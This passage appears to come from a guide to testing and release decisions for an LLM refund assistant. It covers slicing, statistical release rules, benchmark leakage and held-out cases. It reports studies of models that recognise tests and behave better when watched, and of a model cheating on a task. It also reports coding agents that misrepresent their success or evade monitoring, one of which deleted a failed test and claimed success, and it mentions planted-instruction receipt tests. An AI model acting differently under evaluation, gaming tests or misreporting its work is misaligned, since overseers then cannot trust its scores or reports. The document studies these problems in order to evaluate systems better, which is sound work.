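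The refund assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose an update makes it start encouraging customers to return things they would have been happy to keep. Every refund follows the policy, every reply is polite, and customers give it high ratings. It would pass all six slices while costing the shop a lot of money.

A team can search for categories it hasn't listed. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a model's right and wrong answers to an existing test. A second model proposes a possible weakness and writes questions to test for it. The program keeps varied questions that the first model gets wrong, groups them, and describes the weakness each group suggests. For example, it described OpenAI's o3-mini as tending to accept false statements when a prompt repeated them.

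For the refund team, a search like this could suggest new slices. But it starts from an existing test and a written description of the subject, so it is most likely to find weaknesses close to those the team already had in mind. It keeps only failures, so it can't measure how common they are. If it finds none, the team learns little about the assistant, because the search may have missed them.

### When a model recognises the test

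All of these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can change their behavior.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in real use. The tasks were long, and in each one an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often described the test's purpose incorrectly.

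The researchers then changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told, correctly, that the test checked whether it respected warnings. It succeeded 18% of the time when told that the same test checked whether it resisted instructions planted by an attacker.

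Neither figure is the model's true success rate. Telling a model that the test is about respecting warnings comes close to giving it the answer. The test situations may also have been harder than the real ones, which weakens the comparison with real use. The experiment is much stronger evidence that how a model interprets the test's purpose can affect its score.

Other evidence suggests that a model can look safer than it is when it recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers one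 task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested that the added line would have its clearest effect there.

This result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test by mentioning behaviour, and the models were different.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's researchers also tried to reduce the model's suspicion directly, by weakening patterns inside it associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that recognising tests had been keeping its behaviour good, although interfering with a model's internal workings can have other effects.

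Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down, or by how much.

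The assistant may easily recognise the refund team's tests. Perhaps every order number starts with TEST, every customer has the same address, and no order is more than two months old. The team can remove such clues by copying the structure of real order records. It can also run 50 cases with and without a line saying that the conversation tests whether the assistant follows the refund policy. If the scores differ a lot, the team shouldn't expect the assistant to behave in the shop as it does in the tests. Similar scores are only mildly reassuring, since the assistant may have recognised the test in both versions.

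Real conversations are better evidence on this point. OpenAI argues that evidence from real use helps close the gap between benchmarks and deployment, and is less affected by models behaving differently because they are being tested. It also says that outside evaluators usually can't get this evidence because users' conversations are private. But the refund team can compare its test results with its own logs once the assistant is live.

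### Low risk with inadequate evidence

A system can be safe even if the tests don't show it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, made this distinction when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims or habits their developers did not intend) was low. The company lists several limitations to this argument, including that evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

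In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put much less weight on the models' training or the company's safeguards. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

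The METR reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR reached another mixed verdict in November, this time with much more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly to control. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

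The refund team can separate the two questions in the same way. Suppose the payment software, which the language model can't change, blocks any refund above £200 unless a manager approves it. The team then has good reason to believe that no single mistake by the model will cost more than £200, whatever its pass rate. It doesn't need 30,000 clean cases for this, but it does need to check that the block works and that the assistant can't get round it by paying £150 twice.

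This kind of argument holds only while the limit stays in place. METR based its agreement on what the models could do in July 2026, and more capable models would need a new argument. If the shop raises the limit to £2,000 because the assistant has done well so far, the team loses its best reason for calling the risk low and has to rely more on its test results.

### Claims that tests can support

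By these standards, no test can show that a system is safe, but tests can still justify narrower, useful conclusions, as long as the team states what it tested, how many cases it used and where they came from.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. If the sessions were independent, the sampling error on each rate would be only about 0.3 percentage points. The rates may not apply to another company's agents, but readers can judge that because they know the sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work.

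Narrow tests can also lead to real improvements when they resemble real use. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen. The company found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in real use. However, OpenAI doesn't rely on tests alone. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

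For the refund assistant, the team might replace the manager's sentence in the release notes with a claim like this one:

> The team tested version 12 of the refund assistant, with its current model, instructions, tools and filters, on version 2 of the adversarial test set. All the conversations were in English, the assistant ran once on each case, and staff marked every answer. In 50 situations written by staff, a customer disputed a correct refusal four times without adding any facts. The assistant followed the policy in 39 (78%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 87%), compared with 48 when the customer asked four harmless questions instead. The estimated drop is 18 percentage points, with an interval of 6 to 30. In 20 further cases the customer was right to argue, and the assistant corrected its decision in 17. In another 50 cases, drawn from 20 situations, an uploaded receipt contained a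 planted instruction, and the assistant followed none of them. For receipts written in the same way, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6% if the cases are independent, and up to 14% if each situation counts only once. These figures do not forecast performance in live use, because staff wrote the cases and the results under pressure apply only when a pressure is present. The team did not test gifts, other languages, planted instructions in product pages, customers who open several conversations about the same order, or whether the assistant recognised that it was in a test.

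This claim is longer than "safe from instructions hidden in documents", but people can use it. The security staff can see that nobody has tested product pages, which outside sellers write, and can ask for those tests before the assistant starts reading the pages. The head of customer service can see that the assistant gave in to, or otherwise mishandled, about one in five persistent customers and also rejected 3 of the 20 who were right. Simply making the assistant harder to persuade would probably reduce the first number and increase the second. Anyone who knows that one in five of the shop's customers asks about a gift can see that the test provides no evidence about those requests.

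## Using the test set to decide releases and keeping it current

Every few weeks the refund team has a new version of its assistant and must decide whether to release it. A release rule states beforehand which test results block a version, which ones a person has to review, and which ones the team only records. The rule is set beforehand because being strict is harder once the team knows the results. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, had a planned threshold of 90%, but its developers raised it to 95% after they knew the results of version 1.2. The change may have been sensible, but passing a threshold is weaker evidence when the threshold was chosen after the scores were known.

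*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, its instructions, the retrieval method or the documents change.

### Which failures should block a release

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The assistant reveals another customer's details, pays without an identity check or obeys a planted instruction, even once | Block |
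| The pass rate on a slice or its harmless controls falls by more than chance explains | Hold until someone has read the cases that changed |
| Replies become longer or less friendly | Release and record |

The team should first check that a blocking failure is real and not a marking error. One real blocking failure is enough to stop the release, because it shows that the new version can do serious harm. The team should also run the same case on the version now in use. If that version has the same fault, blocking the new one won't protect users from it, and the team may have to switch the feature off.

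A pooled average should not decide a release, because it can hide a large drop in one slice. Suppose a test set has six slices of equal size. If the pass rate on the pushback slice falls from 90% to 60% while the other five each rise by 6 points, the average does not change. A single failed case is usually weak evidence about a system whose answers vary. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, therefore treat the slice as the right unit for deciding whether a system has got worse.

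*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release rule for a marketing assistant, with separate thresholds for five measures. In its first two test runs, the assistant completed every task but cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them, and the rule rejected both builds. A rule based on task success and speed would have released them. The study has no independent measure of harm, so it can't show that releasing them would have harmed users. The rule is also oddly lenient on safety. It rejects a build outright only if a score falls below 70% of its target. The safety target is 95%, which puts the cutoff at 66.5%, so a build that passed 70% of its safety tests would go to manual review.

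A pooled score is still useful as an extra check, because a small fall in every slice may be too small to notice in any one of them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared a Llama model with a version that stored some of its working data less precisely. Over 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, although it rose slightly on one benchmark. A matched test on the pooled answers gave p = 0.00002, but a rule that ignored falls of less than 2 points would have missed the change. The refund team can hold a release because of a bad pooled score, as long as it never uses a good one to approve a release that did badly on a slice.

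The release rule also depends on its test cases. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested release checks on code that language models had repaired after a software library changed. Checks that used typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs, but adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced that to 6.5%. If the shop extends its limit for sale items from 30 days to 45, the team should add a test case in which a customer writes on day 40 before it tests anything else.

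### How often an unchanged assistant fails the rule

Suppose the team holds any release in which a slice's score drops by more than 5 points. The test set has six slices of 50 cases, and the assistant has an independent 90% chance of passing each case on every run. Even if nothing has changed, the difference between two runs of a slice has a standard deviation of 6 points. A drop of three or more cases triggers the rule, and this happens in any given slice about 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the six slices triggers it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, so the team would soon learn to ignore the rule.

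The table compares some remedies. The last column gives the chance of noticing that a slice's true pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%.

| Rule | False alarm, one slice | False alarm, any of six | Notices the real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point rule, one run of each version | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Five runs of each version, averaged | 3% | 17% | 94% |
| 250 cases per slice, one run | 3% | 17% | 94% |
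| One run, then a second run of both versions that must also show the drop | 4% | 22% | 58% |
| One run, then five fresh runs of both versions on any slice that dropped | 0.6% | 4% | 72% |
| Matched test, corrected for six slices, one run | under 1% | under 5% | about 10% |

The matched test almost eliminates false alarms, but with 50 cases it misses nearly every real drop of this size. Running each version five times would raise the chance of detecting one to about 70%. Larger slices do as well as repeated runs and cover more situations, but the team would have to write 1,200 more cases.

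The most efficient approach is probably to run everything once, then repeat only the slices that dropped, five times for each version. For an unchanged assistant, this takes about 1,200 conversations on average, compared with 3,000 for running everything five times. The team has to rerun the old version too, because otherwise any luck in its first score stays in every comparison. With a single confirmation run, repeating only the new version would leave a 39% chance of a false alarm in at least one slice, compared with 22% if both versions are repeated.

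Repeated runs can be expensive. *AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs. At $5 to $15 per run for complex agents, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper's method stops testing as soon as the evidence is clear, which cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments. It also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to tell.

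The 74% also depends on how much the assistant's results vary between runs. In the example, 18% of cases change their result between two runs. Kübler and colleagues found much less variation with the randomness setting at zero. In their tests, 1.3% of results changed on a plain rerun and up to 2.8% changed with different hardware or software. If 2% of the refund results changed at random, the 5-point rule would raise a false alarm in a given slice only about 1% of the time. An assistant that holds long conversations will probably vary more than that, so the team should run its current version twice and count how many results change.

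Small choices in the test can also decide whether a system passes or fails. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) applied a 5-point rule to 31 model releases on four tests sensitive to the order of the answer options. Averaging scores over two orders changed the list of failures for 11 of the releases, removing three failures and adding eight.

### How a test set loses its value

Developers read the failed cases and change the assistant until those cases pass. This is a normal use of a test, but after several rounds a higher score may reflect improvement only on the cases they read.

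Test cases can also leak into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved questions and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

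When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The lower figure understates the model's ability, since it could surely have solved some of those questions without the leak, but the higher figure can't be trusted either.

The evidence for finished assistants is less direct. Two assistants scored 13 and 16 points lower on modified versions of 89 programming tasks, though the modified tasks may simply be harder. On another benchmark, an automated judge counted 9 of 63 tasks where Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden marking tests, compared with one for its predecessor.

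OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this programming test. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details, and these leaks pushed scores up. The company also audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is at least 16% of the full 500. As a result, some correct answers were being marked wrong.

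The refund cases are private, so this kind of leak is less likely. They can also leak more simply, when a developer pastes three failed cases into the assistant's instructions as examples.

Even a secret test stops being useful once every system passes it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) judged that 29 of 60 benchmarks could no longer reliably separate the leading models. The count depends on a cautious choice in their formula, which treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. They found no sign that private tests last longer, but only four of the 60 were private. Secrecy is unlikely to help much here, because hidden cases also become easier as models improve.

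Test cases go out of date. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that use the command line, needed repair within months of a careful release. In 43% of those 28, something outside the test had changed, such as a software package or a website. A refund case can likewise need repair when the returns policy changes.

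### Using held-out cases to detect tuning

Held-out cases are kept from the people and processes that improve the system. In this invented example, the refund team has 200 checked cases. It draws half at random, keeping all versions of a situation together, and gives them to a colleague who does not work on the assistant. The developers see only the other half.

| Assistant | Visible cases passed | Held-out cases passed |
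|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 80% | 79% |
| Version 13 | 86% | 81% |
| Version 14 | 91% | 80% |
| Version 15 | 96% | 80% |

The visible score has risen by 16 points and the held-out score by one. For version 15, the gap between them has a 95% interval of about 7 to 25 points, so chance is a poor explanation. A better one is a line that a developer added to the instructions, telling the assistant that customers who mention a 90-day limit are mistaken. In the held-out cases, a customer claims the limit is 60 days, and the assistant still pays.

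A change in the gap between public and held-out scores is more informative than the gap itself, because the two halves of a test can differ in difficulty from the start. On *AusClinBench*, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the held-out ones, the opposite of what leakage would produce. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which has 500 public and 500 private tasks, reports gaps ranging from 0.8 points higher on the private half to 9.6 points higher on the public half. It treats them as a reason to investigate, not as proof of leakage. In *GIM* (2026), public and private results for 47 model configurations correlated at about 0.97 and showed no visible sign of inflation.

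Held-out cases become less useful as a test if the team consults them too often. Suppose ten versions all have an 80% chance of passing each of 100 held-out cases. The best of the ten will score about 86% by luck alone, and a team that picks it will think it has made progress. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem* describes the same problem on public leaderboards, where developers who receive repeated scores can overfit to hidden questions they have never seen. The refund team should check the held-out score only for versions it intends to release, and move any case a developer has read to the visible half.

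### Renewing the test set

The team could renew the set every three months, in these steps:

1. Draw 30 live conversations that went wrong, such as refunds that staff reversed, and 30 at random from those that seemed to go well. The second group shows what ordinary requests now look like, and a few of them will turn out to be failures that nobody noticed.
2. Remove personal details, then write a neutral and a pressured version of each conversation and have people check them as before.
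3. Assign a random half of the new situations to the held-out cases before running any of them.
4. Retire cases that no longer separate the assistants the team compares, and correct those that a policy change has made wrong.
5. Keep a fixed core of perhaps 100 cases, some of them held out, to follow the trend. If a policy change makes a core case invalid, drop it from both sides of the comparison.
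6. Save the result under a new version number, with a list of changes and the judge, simulated user, number of runs and time limits.

Time limits belong on that list because they can change a result as much as the test cases do. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two agent programs running the same model.

Teams can keep using retired cases. Anthropic recommends moving cases with high pass rates into a regression set, which the team runs continuously to check that the system can still do what it used to do. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* adds that the team responsible for each incident in live use should write it up as a permanent case in that set.

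Comparisons take less computation when stable cases are removed. Kübler's group ran a model ten times with some added randomness and found 5,604 of 12,032 questions whose result never changed. Leaving those out nearly halved the test and kept 86% of the changes in results that one compressed version of the model caused. But the score on the remaining questions is not an ordinary pass rate, and the omitted questions still belong in the regression set.

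### Comparing scores from different versions

Renewing the test set makes it harder to tell whether the assistant has improved. In Maiorano's study, the test grew from 59 cases to 133, and the pass rate fell from mostly 100% to between 95% and 99%. Maiorano attributes this to harder cases, which is plausible, but the assistant could also have got slightly worse. A separate score for the original 59 cases would have helped distinguish the two explanations. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by publishing each version's results separately and never combining them. That is safe for a public benchmark, but a product team needs to know whether its own system is getting better or worse.

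The simplest solution is to run the old assistant on the new test. If its model is no longer available, the team can compare the two assistants on the cases that both versions of the test share. Suppose assistant 20 passed 160 of 200 cases, or 80%. The next version of the test keeps 100 of those cases and replaces the rest, and assistant 21 passes 148, or 74%. On the shared cases, assistant 20 passed 80 and assistant 21 passes 84, so the lower total comes from the new cases. If 14 shared cases improved and 10 got worse, the 95% interval for the change is about −6 to 14 points. The team can't claim an improvement from this result, but it shows no sign of a decline.

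Another method is to run many systems on both versions and fit a line between the scores. Buchanan's group did this with 19 agents after repairing Terminal-Bench:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60% on the old version should score about 64.5% on the new one. The rankings barely changed overall, with a correlation of 0.958, but the line relating old scores to new ones predicted some agents' scores poorly. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored more than 7 points higher than predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. A conversion like this is accurate enough for a long-term chart, but not for choosing between two similar systems.

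Errors also build up when a team links each version only to the one before. If every link has a margin of about 10 points, as in the refund example, four links in a row have a margin of about 19. The fixed core avoids this because the team can compare this year's assistant with last year's on the same cases. However, developers get to know those cases, so the trend on the held-out part of the core is more reliable.
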